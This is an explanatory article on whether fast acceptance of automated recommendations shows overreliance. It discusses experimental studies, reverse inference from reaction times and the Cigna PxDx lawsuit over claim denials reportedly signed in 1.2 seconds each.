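# Decision time as a sign of reliance on automated advice

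## What is being timed when a person reviews a recommendation

In research on automated advice, decision time is the time a person takes to accept or reject a machine's recommendation. Computers can log it easily, and researchers, hospitals and courts have treated very short times as a sign that the person accepted the advice without checking it. This is a reverse inference, which reasons from a measurement back to the mental process that supposedly produced it. Its reliability depends on knowing what else could have produced the same decision time.

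Suppose a clinician in an emergency department opens a wrist X-ray that software has labelled "fractured" and accepts the label three seconds later. Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, studied a program of this kind on about 2,300 trauma cases. It labels an image "positive" when its score for a fracture reaches 90%, "doubt" between 50% and 90%, and "negative" below that. Counting "positive" and "doubt" together as a flag, they found that about 94% of flags pointed to a real fracture. A clinician who accepted every flag without looking would therefore be right about 94 times in 100. One who studied each flag closely would accept nearly all the same flags, and the two would differ only on the six or so false ones. Either clinician could accept a correct label in three seconds, and so could one who saw an obvious break at a glance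 or had read the X-ray before the label arrived.

### Relying well and relying badly

Decision latency is the time from when a recommendation appears to when the person accepts or rejects it. It does not measure whether the person relied on the machine well, which depends on whether the recommendation was right.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
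| Recommendation is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The top left cell is ambiguous, because a clinician who accepts a correct label is counted there whether or not they checked it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten sort decisions this way. Ten others use a stricter scheme, which requires the person's initial judgment, given before the recommendation appears. It counts only decisions where that judgment differed from the recommendation, because researchers cannot infer reliance when the two agreed from the start. Under the version in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a person overrelies only by switching from a right answer to wrong advice.

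That restriction matters for timing because people decide faster when the advice matches their own answer. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 online participants to predict whether university students would drop out. Each participant gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The final answer took 54% as long when the AI agreed with the first answer as when it disagreed. Quick acceptances are therefore more common when the AI agrees with the person's first answer, and these cases give the least evidence about reliance.

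### When the clock starts

Experimenters present advice in two main ways. In the concurrent design, the person sees the recommendation together with the case, such as an X-ray that is already labeled. In the sequential design, the person studies the case alone and commits to an initial judgment, then sees the recommendation and may revise. Raees and Papangelis counted 20 studies with the sequential design and 4 with the concurrent one, and some papers used both.

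In the concurrent design, time measured from the appearance of the recommendation includes taking in the case and the advice, weighing the two and answering. In the sequential design, it includes only the second look, when most of the thinking may already be done. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), eight veterinary radiologists gave provisional diagnoses on 40 animal X-rays before seeing the AI's. They then changed 70 of 10,560 findings. Even where their diagnosis had conflicted with the AI's, they revised about 5%. Someone who timed only that second stage could easily conclude that the radiologists hadn't read the X-rays carefully, when they had already done so in the first stage.

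People also make up their minds early when no experimenter asks them to. In the timed medical scenarios of *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants could pick an answer before the recommendation appeared. They had already done so in 58 of the 70 decisions where the recommendation was wrong, and they switched answers in three of those 58.

Timing the whole task closes this gap, but the total then depends on the design. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had online participants prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by following a set of rules. In the untimed blocks of the first experiment, participants took 48 seconds per puzzle when the advice appeared at the start and 65 seconds when it appeared after they gave an initial answer. In a second experiment, where the untimed participants never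 saw a timer, the times were nearly equal (76 and 79 seconds). On timed puzzles, the researchers recommended spending 60 seconds on the initial answer and 20 on revising it, which suggests how they expected participants to divide their thinking.

Older work on automation also uses confusing terms. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) describe two measures that researchers interpret in opposite ways, so a result about one does not carry over to the other. "Decision time" is the time from a recommendation to the person's answer, and researchers take a short time as a sign of trust. "Response time" is the time from an event such as an alarm to the person's reaction, and researchers take a long time as a sign of trust, reasoning that an operator who relies on the automation is unprepared to step in. Kohn and colleagues call the evidence for this second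 interpretation mixed.

The time the software takes to produce its analysis is not part of the person's decision time, although a delay can itself influence people. In the emergency department studied in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, fracture software took eight minutes on average to return its analysis, long enough for a clinician to have read the film unaided. A rapid acceptance after such a wait is closer to the sequential design than to the concurrent one, even if the software's log makes it look otherwise. Clinical records can also overstate how long a person spent deciding. The rib-fracture program in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* needed a median of 10.6 seconds, against 3.3 hours for the radiologists' reports. Most of those hours must have been queueing,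 since a single chest film does not take that long to read.

### What fills the seconds

Even with the clock started and stopped in the right places, latency is a mixture. A rough account would be:

decision latency = reading + weighing + responding + interruption

Only deliberation time, the time spent weighing the recommendation, bears directly on whether the person checked it. Treating the total time as a sum of separate parts is a simplification, since people weigh as they read, but it shows how a change in one part can change the total even when the others stay the same.

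Reading often takes up the largest share of the measured time. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), participants took about 41 seconds per task when they saw only a recommendation and 57 when the screen also showed evidence. They may have spent the extra 16 seconds thinking about the evidence or just reading it. Some experimenters try to exclude reading time. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, made the AI's explanation appear word by word and started timing only once it was complete. For participants who got a prediction without an explanation, timing began when the prediction appeared. The recorded times therefore exclude different parts of the task in the two conditions.

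Subtracting search time from decision time can reverse a result. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), 32 people wearing a headset chose which of four coffee machines in a building would serve them soonest, with an AI suggestion on display. They used either a flat map or an "X-ray" view that let them see through the walls. Raw decision times were longer with the X-ray view, at 13.03 seconds against 12.08. Two of the researchers then went through the video frame by frame and subtracted the time people had spent looking for the first two machines. This reduced the X-ray time to 11.23 seconds, shorter than the time with the map. The X-ray view also led to about twice as much overreliance, 1.41 decisions in every eight against 0.72. Overreliance is therefore associated with slower decisions in the raw times and faster decisions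 in the corrected ones. The researchers acknowledge that the correction is approximate, because finding two machines is only a proxy for the moment when deciding begins.

The recorded time also includes the time it takes to respond. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) stated a belief, saw an AI recommendation and could then move a slider to revise. Longer times went with larger revisions, but moving a slider is slow, so part of that time came after the decision and isn't evidence of how the person reached it. When the AI confirmed a belief that was already extreme and the participant left the slider alone, the median time was still 2 seconds. Some of that may have been spent thinking, but the log data can't be used to separate thinking from clicking.

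If two seconds can pass with nothing changed, a three-second review seems to leave very little time to weigh the recommendation, though that may be enough for a practised reviewer. The sleep technologists in *World of ScoreCraft* (2025) classified night recordings one short stretch at a time. Judging by the reported figures, they averaged roughly 2.3 seconds per stretch. Even at that pace, on conventional recordings they spent 0.3 seconds longer when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They may have noticed the errors, or the ambiguous stretches may have been hard for both the software and the technologists.

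### Long tails and where to cut them

Decision times cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit, so most are short and a few are much longer. In the drop-out experiment by Spillner and colleagues, final decisions averaged 13.2 seconds, but the median was 5.9 seconds. Interruptions account for only part of this skew. *On the efficacy of procedures to normalize Ex-Gaussian distributions* describes an explanation in which a response consists of a decision stage, whose durations are heavily skewed, followed by a stage of choosing and making the movement, whose durations are spread symmetrically around their average. Evidence-accumulation models, in which evidence builds up until one option reaches a threshold, offer a related explanation.

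Suppose a clinician accepts nine labels in 3 seconds each and a tenth in 123 seconds, because the phone rang. The mean is 15 seconds, which is not close to any of the ten times. The median is 3 seconds. Researchers who prefer to keep every value take logarithms, which turn differences into ratios, so that going from 2 to 4 seconds counts as much as going from 20 to 40. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 4.3 seconds. Both methods reduce the influence of long times, which can obscure useful information. If the clinician had instead spent those two minutes discovering that the tenth label was wrong, the median would still be 3 seconds and would not reflect the only checking in the record.

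Many researchers instead drop the longest times, and their choice of cutoff can favour a conclusion. Marusich and colleagues dropped decisions more than three standard deviations above a participant's own average, 2.3% of the total. *Who Goes First?* treats anything over 15 minutes on one image as a break, although the radiologists said that complex cases take 10 to 20 minutes; moving the limit to 10 or 20 did not change the findings. In the coffee-machine experiment, the limit was 20 seconds. It removed 19 of 256 decisions made with the see-through view and AI but only 8 of 256 made with the map and AI, which makes the slower display look faster than it was. Cutoffs for short times deserve even more suspicion here. Swaroop and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than 3 seconds on three or more puzzles, which is sensible in an online experiment but also removes the people whose speed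 an auditor would want to understand.

Vankov (2023), in *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers*, found 25 different methods of handling extreme times in 35 papers on a single well-known effect in psychology, none with a stated justification. In his simulations of experiments with no real difference between conditions, trying three methods and keeping whichever gave a significant result doubled the rate of false positives, and trying six tripled it. Collecting more data did not help. A claim that fast reviewers make more errors is therefore much more credible if the researchers set their cut-offs for extreme times beforehand.

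### Three comparisons that look alike

"Faster decisions are worse" can be a claim about people, cases or conditions, and evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

If a hospital ranks its clinicians by median decision time, a low median may only reflect a clinician's habitual pace. People differ a good deal in how fast they decide. After Spillner and colleagues accounted for the type of explanation, agreement with the AI and several other factors, about a quarter of the remaining variation in log-transformed decision times lay between participants. Direct evidence linking a person's speed to overreliance can also be shaky. Swaroop and colleagues concluded that people who overrely more are faster on average, but the correlations they report are −0.04 and −0.02, which are practically zero and inconsistent with the very small p-values beside them.

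An auditor who asks whether a clinician handled this X-ray unusually fast is comparing cases within one person. In that comparison, decision time mainly reflects how hard each case is. In an image task described in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), the same person's initial judgments were 2.2 percentage points less accurate for every additional 10 seconds, presumably because people spend longer on cases they find hard. This does not mean that hurrying would have made them more accurate. Pooling everyone's decisions mixes differences between people with differences between cases. Spillner and colleagues report that final answers given in under 2 seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took over 20 seconds. The gap could arise because faster people were more accurate, because easier cases took less time, or both.

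Comparing conditions means changing something and measuring the effect on groups or averages. *The implementation of artificial intelligence in upper extremity surgery* cites a study in which AI assistance cut reading time by 6.3 seconds per case and raised the share of fractures that readers caught from 64.8% to 75.2%. The AI caused both improvements, and the result doesn't show whether any particular fast reading was careful. To learn the effect of time itself, an experimenter has to control it. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, therefore separate times that people choose freely from limits or delays that an experimenter imposes. The three seconds taken to accept the X-ray label were freely chosen, by one person on one case.

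There are three main views of what decision time means. The first is that quick acceptance shows uncritical reliance, because a person who answers that fast has not weighed the case. The second is that quick acceptance mostly shows an easy case, prior agreement or skill, so competent review is usually fast. The third is that decision time has no fixed meaning and is informative only when modeled together with the person's choices.

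## The view that quick acceptance shows uncritical reliance

Some people who hold this view treat speed as a sign of trust in the machine. Others argue only that a fast reviewer did too little work. The second argument is harder to answer, and it has come up in a U.S. federal court case over insurance claims that doctors reportedly denied in an average of 1.2 seconds each.

### Speed as a sign of trust

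Kohn and colleagues' review lists short decision times as a sign of trust, which they treat as an attitude, a willingness to depend on a machine that might be wrong. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they look for the behaviour it should produce. People who trust a recommendation have little reason to compare it with the alternatives and can accept it straight away, while those who doubt it take longer because they want to consider the options first. Slow decisions therefore count as a sign of distrust or a lack of trust.

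Kohn and colleagues illustrate the measure with an experiment by Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski (2017) on trust between users and software agents. They also cite Alarcon and Ryan (2018), who worked on how people judge the trustworthiness of computer code, for the idea that short and long decision times come from different ways of evaluating. On that account, a fast decision may rest on a rule of thumb, such as "this program has been right all week", which takes the same time to apply whether it is good or bad.

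Decision time is an attractive measure of trust because a computer can log it for every decision without interrupting the work, whereas a questionnaire interrupts the work and so can be given only occasionally. But inferring trust from decision time is a reverse inference, from a fast decision back to one of its possible causes. Suppose a clinician accepts 100 X-ray labels, 20 of them without checking, and each of those 20 takes under three seconds. The clinician checks the other 80, but 40 of them need only a glance and also take under three seconds. The clinician therefore checked 40 of the 60 labels accepted quickly, so a fast acceptance doesn't show that the clinician skipped the check.

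Kohn and colleagues give a similar warning about all behavioural measures. A busy person may accept a machine's advice while distrusting it, because they have no attention to spare. Kohn and colleagues recommend collecting people's own ratings of trust alongside the behaviour. The remedy for a hospital depends on whether the cause is trust or workload. An overworked reviewer who skips checks is as dangerous as a trusting one, but training people to be more sceptical will not help someone who has 200 films to read.

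### The reasoning from effort

The other version of the view is that people weigh the effort and time a check takes against what they might gain from it. This version doesn't depend on any claim about attitudes. Some experimenters deliberately make checking burdensome. Kohn and colleagues mention an experiment in which each check carried a 30-second penalty.

The trade-off fits in one line. A person who acts on it checks a recommendation when

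p × L > c

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, L is the loss that a check would prevent and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and always catches an error. If the advice is wrong 35% of the time, checking pays whenever an uncaught error would cost the person more than about 29 seconds. If the advice is wrong 10% of the time, the error has to cost more than 100 seconds. As a machine becomes more reliable, people have less reason to check it.

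Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, draw the same prediction from older models of how operators monitor machinery. They expect people who work with reliable advice to check it less, decide faster, trust it more, find the work easier and accept more of the advice's rare mistakes.

On this account, skipping a check may be reasonable for the reviewer, who bears c, but somebody else often bears L. A clinician who accepts a fracture label without checking it saves ten seconds, but the patient suffers the consequences if a fracture is missed. Hospitals therefore have good reason to want evidence of checking, and decision time is the evidence they already have.

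The reasoning applies to deliberation time, but a log records only decision latency. The log also doesn't show how long a proper check would have taken, and an easy case may need only a brief one.

### The minimum-time argument

One way to rule out easy cases and skill as explanations for quick acceptance is to find a time too short for any check. Let m be the least time anyone would need to open and read a file. If a review took less than m, the reviewer did not read the file. The case may have been easy, but the reviewer could not have seen that from a file they had not read. Skill does not explain the speed either, provided that m is based on the fastest competent reader.

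Experimenters use this argument routinely. Gegoff and colleagues excluded three participants who answered more than 5% of their trials in under a second. Each trial showed a map, two vehicles, several ratings and a recommendation, which is more than anyone could take in that quickly.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, m must be a true minimum, not an average. If clinicians take 40 seconds on average to read a file, a 20-second reading may be hasty, but it is possible. Second, the recorded time must cover all the time the reviewer spent on the case, including any earlier look at it. Third, the file must contain something the reviewer needed to see, because otherwise a reviewer who never opened it may still have reviewed the case properly.

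Even when only the average review time is available, it limits how many cases can have received a full reading. If a full reading takes at least time m and the reviews took a total time T, at most T/m cases can have been read in full. As a share of all cases, that is at most the average time divided by m, however unevenly the reviewers spread their time.

### The Cigna dispute

The American health insurer Cigna has used a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compares the procedure on a medical bill with the submitted diagnosis and picks out bills that do not meet Cigna's coverage policies. A doctor, whom Cigna calls a medical director, then accepts the recommendation to refuse payment by signing off on the denial.

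In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of PxDx, Cigna's automated process. According to Business Insurance's *Cigna automated process ‘often yields unexpected medical bills’* (2023), the investigation reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from corporate documents and interviews with former Cigna officials. Patients then sued, and their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files.

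Multiplying 300,000 by 1.2 seconds gives 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. Over two months, that is a little over two hours per working day for all the doctors combined. Nobody has published a minimum time for reading one of these files, so the table below uses several possible minimums.

| If opening and reading a file takes at least | Most files the doctors could have read in 100 hours | Share of 300,000 denials |
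|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 72,000 | 24% |
| 10 seconds | 36,000 | 12% |
| 30 seconds | 12,000 | 4% |
| 60 seconds | 6,000 | 2% |

If the reported average is right and includes all the time the doctors spent, they left most of the files unread, even assuming a file takes only five seconds to read.

The 1.2 seconds is an average, not a time measured for any one claim. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a remark repeated in Becker's' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. That is 0.2 seconds per claim, a sixth of the reported average. At that pace the 300,000 denials would have taken less than 17 hours, so either other sign-offs went more slowly or the doctor was speaking loosely. When a doctor approves 50 denials with one click, that is one decision, and dividing its time by 50 doesn't show how long the doctor spent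 deciding each claim.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure and what the plaintiffs infer from it. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the system existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph that contains the figure and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted using PxDx for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments, and to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

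In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in which both sides outlined their case, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't offer one of their own. They also said the figure would not support the lawsuit even if it were accurate. By their account, a medical director reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

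That reply changes the value of m, because reading a patient's medical history takes far longer than comparing a procedure with a diagnosis code. A doctor who already knows the policy might compare the codes very quickly. The plaintiffs answer that state rules require a thorough investigation of each bill, which they take to include the patient's records. Much of the disagreement is about what the doctors had to read, and timing data cannot settle that. But the pace the former doctor described would fail even Cigna's easier standard, because a fifth of a second is too short to read two codes.

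A denial can be correct even if the doctor did not read the file, and signing a correct denial counts as appropriate reliance. Cigna's lawyers point out that ProPublica itself reported that PxDx identified claims Cigna "had a right to deny". Measuring overreliance would require reviewing a sample of the denials in full and counting how many claims should have been paid. Appeals are a poor substitute for that review. Cigna says its doctors can and would reverse a denial when an appeal shows medical need, but the plaintiffs say only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a figure taken from a report on plans sold through the public insurance marketplaces, not from Cigna's own records.

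### What the court decided

Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, and Judge Dale Drozd ruled on 31 March 2025. At that stage, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law.

California allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The plaintiffs alleged that PxDx made the denials and that the doctors, who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, could not even oversee it. This is the minimum-time argument, but the court assumed its main premise, the 1.2-second average, without deciding how long the doctors took. The ruling allowed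 the plaintiffs to try to prove that figure.

The judge did weigh evidence on a separate question, whether PxDx had handled each plaintiff's claim at all. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter and that no such letters existed for three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs offered no evidence against this, so the court found that those three claims had never gone through PxDx and dismissed those plaintiffs' complaints about the process. Those three plaintiffs had made their own reverse inference, that PxDx must have been used because their claims were denied. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits. The other three could still argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in their interests, and two of them could also sue under California's unfair-competition law.

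Abdulhussein Abbas, one of the three plaintiffs, has since dropped out under the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August 2026, leaving Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Only Dababneh still has an unfair-competition claim, the claim for which the judge cited the 1.2 seconds. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), dated 24 August, the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the plaintiffs file their request to represent a wider class of patients by 29 October 2026, with the last brief due on 15 March 2027. The existing schedule put the trial on 30 November 2027.

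Records of which files the doctors opened would be better evidence than any average decision time. They would settle the plaintiffs' main factual question without an inference from time.

### When the advice becomes more reliable

The reasoning from effort predicts that people who get more reliable advice will decide faster and miss more of its errors. Gegoff and colleagues tested both predictions. Their 193 participants each ran 120 simulated missions and had up to 60 seconds on each to choose between two uninhabited vehicles. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An automated aid recommended one vehicle. The aid was 65% reliable for about half the participants and 90% reliable for the rest.

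As predicted, participants made correct decisions faster with the more reliable aid, taking an average of 14.3 seconds, compared with 17.2 seconds with the less reliable one. They also trusted the more reliable aid more, rating it 3.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.30 for the other. The researchers found the same effects on the 90 of 120 missions that were identical for both groups, including in whether the advice was right, so easier cases cannot explain the difference.

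The results gave less support to the prediction about errors. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected wrong recommendations. But participants whose screen showed in detail how the aid had calculated its scores rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid and 65% from the more reliable one. That difference is statistically significant, though the reported p-value of .02 fits a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. The estimates are also rough, because each participant with the 90% aid saw at most 12 wrong recommendations. The experiment shows that people can speed up without a clear rise in overreliance, but it doesn't rule out a modest rise.

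The results for the detailed screen count more directly against the idea that speed equals trust. Participants who had it made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds on average, compared with 18.0 seconds for those with a plainer screen. This difference is larger than the effect of reliability, yet the two groups gave similar trust ratings and rejected wrong recommendations about equally often. Participants with the detailed screen also more often accepted correct advice while accurately judging whether the aid's information was sound (94% of the time, against 88%). The detailed screen probably sped up decisions by helping people find what they needed sooner, but the times alone would have suggested that it made them more trusting.

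All these averages exclude incorrect decisions, including those where participants accepted wrong advice. The first view is mainly about such decisions, so the experiment cannot show whether participants made them unusually quickly.

### Speeding up over a long session

Zhang, Tong and colleagues tracked both speed and overreliance in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation from five options, with an AI's prediction shown above the text. Every block of five biographies contained one wrong prediction, so the researchers could see whether people became more likely to accept errors as they went on. Some participants did all 50 in one sitting, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart.

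For people who worked in one sitting, the fitted time per biography fell from about 24 seconds at the start to about 10 at the end, while the share who accepted the wrong prediction rose from about 47% to 60%. The researchers had shuffled the order, so the trend cannot have come from later biographies being easier. This supports this view better than a comparison of fast and slow cases would, because those cases could differ in difficulty.

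Practice could have produced part of the speedup. People learn where to look on a screen and which words reveal an occupation, so they would get faster even if they checked every prediction. The analysis also used averages across participants at each point in the series, and two averages that both change over an hour will appear related even if neither affects the other. The analysis did not test whether the people who sped up most accepted more errors, or whether the fastest decisions were the wrong ones.

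Participants who worked in short sessions also sped up, from about 51 seconds per biography to about 26. Overreliance rose among those who saw explanations with the predictions, as it did in the single sitting, but fell slightly among those who saw none, even though they also got faster. Zhang and colleagues advise caution about this exception because the sample was small.

People in the short sessions were slower overall than those who worked in one sitting, and they accepted more wrong predictions, according to the researchers' trend analysis. If slowness were a sign of care, they should have accepted fewer. The researchers suspect many of them were reading on phones, which would slow their reading without making them think more. The difference in overreliance is uncertain, because it was not significant when the researchers compared participants' individual totals.

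Zhang and colleagues expected short sessions to keep people alert, but participants complained about having so many. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the long series wore people down or whether people come to trust an AI more as they use it, with or without good reason. A hospital that saw a reviewer's decision times halve over a shift could not tell either, and the reviewer might also have become faster through practice. Zhang and colleagues did know that people in the single sitting were accepting more errors, because the researchers had placed a known error in every block.

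## The view that quick acceptance mostly shows easy cases, agreement and skill

People who think most quick acceptances do not show undue reliance agree that some reviewers approve everything without reading it. But they argue that speed alone cannot identify these reviewers, because careful reviewers are also fast when a case is easy, when they already agree with the recommendation, or when they have long experience. The fullest version of this argument comes from research on generosity, where economists and psychologists disagreed about what a fast choice shows.

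### Fast choices and strong preferences

Dual-process theories divide thinking into a quick, automatic kind, often called intuition, and a slower, deliberate kind. Some researchers have used response times to tell the two apart. They reasoned that if people give money away faster than they keep it, generosity must be intuitive. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, objected that this is a reverse inference. Even if automatic responses are fast, a fast response need not be automatic, because people also choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option.

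They illustrate this with a choice between drinks. People offered good ales and cheap bourbons will choose ale quickly, and people offered cheap ales and good bourbons will choose bourbon quickly, but neither result shows which drink people favour by instinct. Similarly, if a hospital's software mostly flags obvious fractures, clinicians will accept its flags quickly because the X-rays are easy, whatever they think of the software.

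Part of the evidence comes from a dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. Twenty-five people each made 70 choices between a division that favoured themselves and one that was kinder to the receiver. They chose selfishly 64% of the time, typically taking 2,822 milliseconds for selfish choices and 3,100 for generous ones. The more often someone chose selfishly, the faster their selfish choices tended to be compared with their generous ones, and people who chose each option about half the time showed almost no gap. On the old reasoning that faster choices are intuitive, the overall gap would have made selfishness look intuitive.

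Krajbich and colleagues then used each person's choices to estimate how much that person valued money for the receiver, and from that, how much the two options differed in value in each choice. When the difference in value was similar, selfish and generous choices took about the same time. With only 25 people, the analysis could have missed a small effect, but the original difference in decision time no longer supports a claim about intuition.

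An experimenter can even create such a gap by selecting the questions. In a second dataset, 41 people answered 216 questions, each offering a choice between $25 immediately and an equal or larger sum later. They took about equally long to choose either option. The researchers then analyzed only the answers to 140 questions on which the immediate payment was fairly attractive. In this subset of the same answers, people chose the immediate payment about a tenth of a second faster than they chose to wait, a statistically significant difference.

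The most direct test used a public-goods game. Each of four players receives 40 units of money and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter enlarges the pot and divides it equally among the players. In an earlier study by Rand, Greene and Nowak, each unit in the pot paid half a unit to every player, and faster players gave more. Krajbich and colleagues had 175 people play at that payoff, a lower one and a higher one.

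| Return to each player per unit given | Average share given | Faster half gave | Slower half gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 (the original payoff) | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

When giving was cheap, faster players were more generous, as in the earlier study. When giving was expensive, faster players were more selfish. At the original payoff, the difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction to the earlier result. Krajbich and colleagues attribute this to their participants giving slightly less than half their money (47%), while those in the earlier study gave slightly more than half. That fits their theory, but 47% is too close to 50% to make the explanation convincing. The contrast between the lowest and highest payoffs is stronger evidence because the same people produced both patterns.

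If most recommendations are clearly right, the evidence will usually favour accepting them. Acceptances will then be faster than rejections even among reviewers who weigh every case. An auditor who found that acceptances took 4 seconds and rejections took 12 might have learned only that the software is usually right.

The critique doesn't settle the case of a reviewer who accepts every recommendation. Krajbich and colleagues left out five other people in the dictator game who always chose the selfish option, because they had no generous choices to compare. A reviewer who accepts everything likewise has no rejections to compare. The correction for strength of preference doesn't help, because it estimates preferences from choices, and someone who accepts out of habit would look like someone who strongly prefers accepting. So although the critique shows that speed doesn't prove a reviewer is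 accepting out of habit, its analysis couldn't rule that out for someone who always accepts.

Slow choices are more informative than fast ones. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, analysed choices about gambles, delayed payments and sharing money. Very long times occurred almost only when people were nearly indifferent between the options, whereas short times occurred at any strength of preference. People were also less consistent when they were slow. In the gambling task, they faced each question twice. The choices they later reversed had taken 2.36 seconds the first time, compared with 1.4 seconds for the choices they repeated. Most of these decisions took one to three seconds, so the pattern may not hold for a long case file. If it does, a slow acceptance suggests that the reviewer found the case close, while a fast one is consistent with most explanations.

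### The reply from dual-process researchers

In a commentary on *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) accept that nobody should call a response intuitive merely because it was fast. They say dual-process theorists had already rejected this mistake, which they call the labelling fallacy. They object that Krajbich and colleagues wrote as if the mistake undermined every use of response times, when some uses avoid it.

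Their main example is a puzzle in which two pieces of information conflict. A description makes Paul sound like a doctor, but 99.5% of the people in his group are nurses. Most people go with the description. In experiments by De Neys and Glumicic, people who did so took roughly five seconds longer when the numbers contradicted the description than when the two agreed. They gave the same kind of answer both times, so a preference for one answer over the other cannot explain the delay. Most likely, they noticed the conflict but went with the description anyway.

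Both sides predict that conflict slows people down, but Pennycook and colleagues argue that the pattern of delays favours dual-process theories. Weakening the numbers from 995 people against 5 to 700 against 300 shrank the delay among people who went with the description, but didn't change the times of those who went with the numbers. On their account, the second group spent their time overcoming the stereotype, which was equally strong in both versions. They admit that an evidence-accumulation model could explain the first result, but think the second would be hard to explain that way. Their argument concerns one family of puzzles and doesn't settle which theory is right.

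Auditors can compare a person's decision times when the information conflicts with their times when it doesn't, and this works under either theory. They can't infer uncritical thinking from a single fast answer, an inference that neither side defends. Suppose a clinician accepts a correct fracture label in three seconds, then takes three seconds to accept a label that the X-ray plainly contradicts. The clinician probably did not notice the contradiction. If the second acceptance took nine seconds, the clinician may have noticed it and deferred to the software anyway. More practice at reading X-rays might help with the first problem, but the second calls for more willingness to overrule the software.

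### When the advice matches the reviewer's own answer

When advice agrees with people's initial judgment, they have much less reason to take time because there is no conflict to resolve. In the drop-out experiment by Spillner and colleagues, final answers took 54% as long when the AI agreed, but some of that difference could have come from the cases being easy. People and software both tend to be right on easy cases, so they agree more often on them.

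An experiment that assigned agreement at random rules this out. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people short descriptions of patients. Participants chose one of three diagnoses, heard a spoken recommendation and chose again. A script made the recommendations agree with each participant on four cases and contradict them on the other four, whatever they had answered. Final choices took an estimated 2.6 seconds after agreement and 4.7 seconds after contradiction. The time after agreement was about 55% of the time after contradiction, almost the same as in the drop-out experiment. Timing started after the recording ended, so the difference doesn't come from time spent listening, although participants could have made up their minds while they listened.

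Participants changed their diagnosis in 1.2% of cases when the AI agreed with it and 45.7% when the AI contradicted it. In the agreeing cases, they had chosen the diagnosis themselves before the AI gave it, but a log of those cases alone would show people accepting an AI's diagnosis in under three seconds almost every time.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the speed less favourably, as part of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Agreement raised participants' confidence from 4.46 to 5.42 on a seven-point scale, while contradiction lowered it by only 0.09. It can be reasonable to feel surer when an adviser agrees, and participants did not know that this one was following a script, but it is harder to justify losing so little confidence when the adviser disagrees. The researchers did not score the diagnoses for accuracy, so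 the experiment shows that agreement speeds up decisions but not how often the quick answers were right.

Spillner and colleagues also found that people who took longer over their first answer took longer over their second. They report that each doubling of the first time added 26% to the second, but their published coefficient of 0.234 implies about 18% if, as seems likely, they used natural logarithms for both times. They suggest that people who were unsure at first gave the AI's suggestion more thought. The pattern could also arise because a complicated student record takes longer to read both times. The face-judging experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* is slight evidence against their suggestion, because the time people spent on their first answer did not by itself predict whether they revised it after the AI's advice. On either explanation, people who answer a simple case quickly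 will often be quick the second time too.

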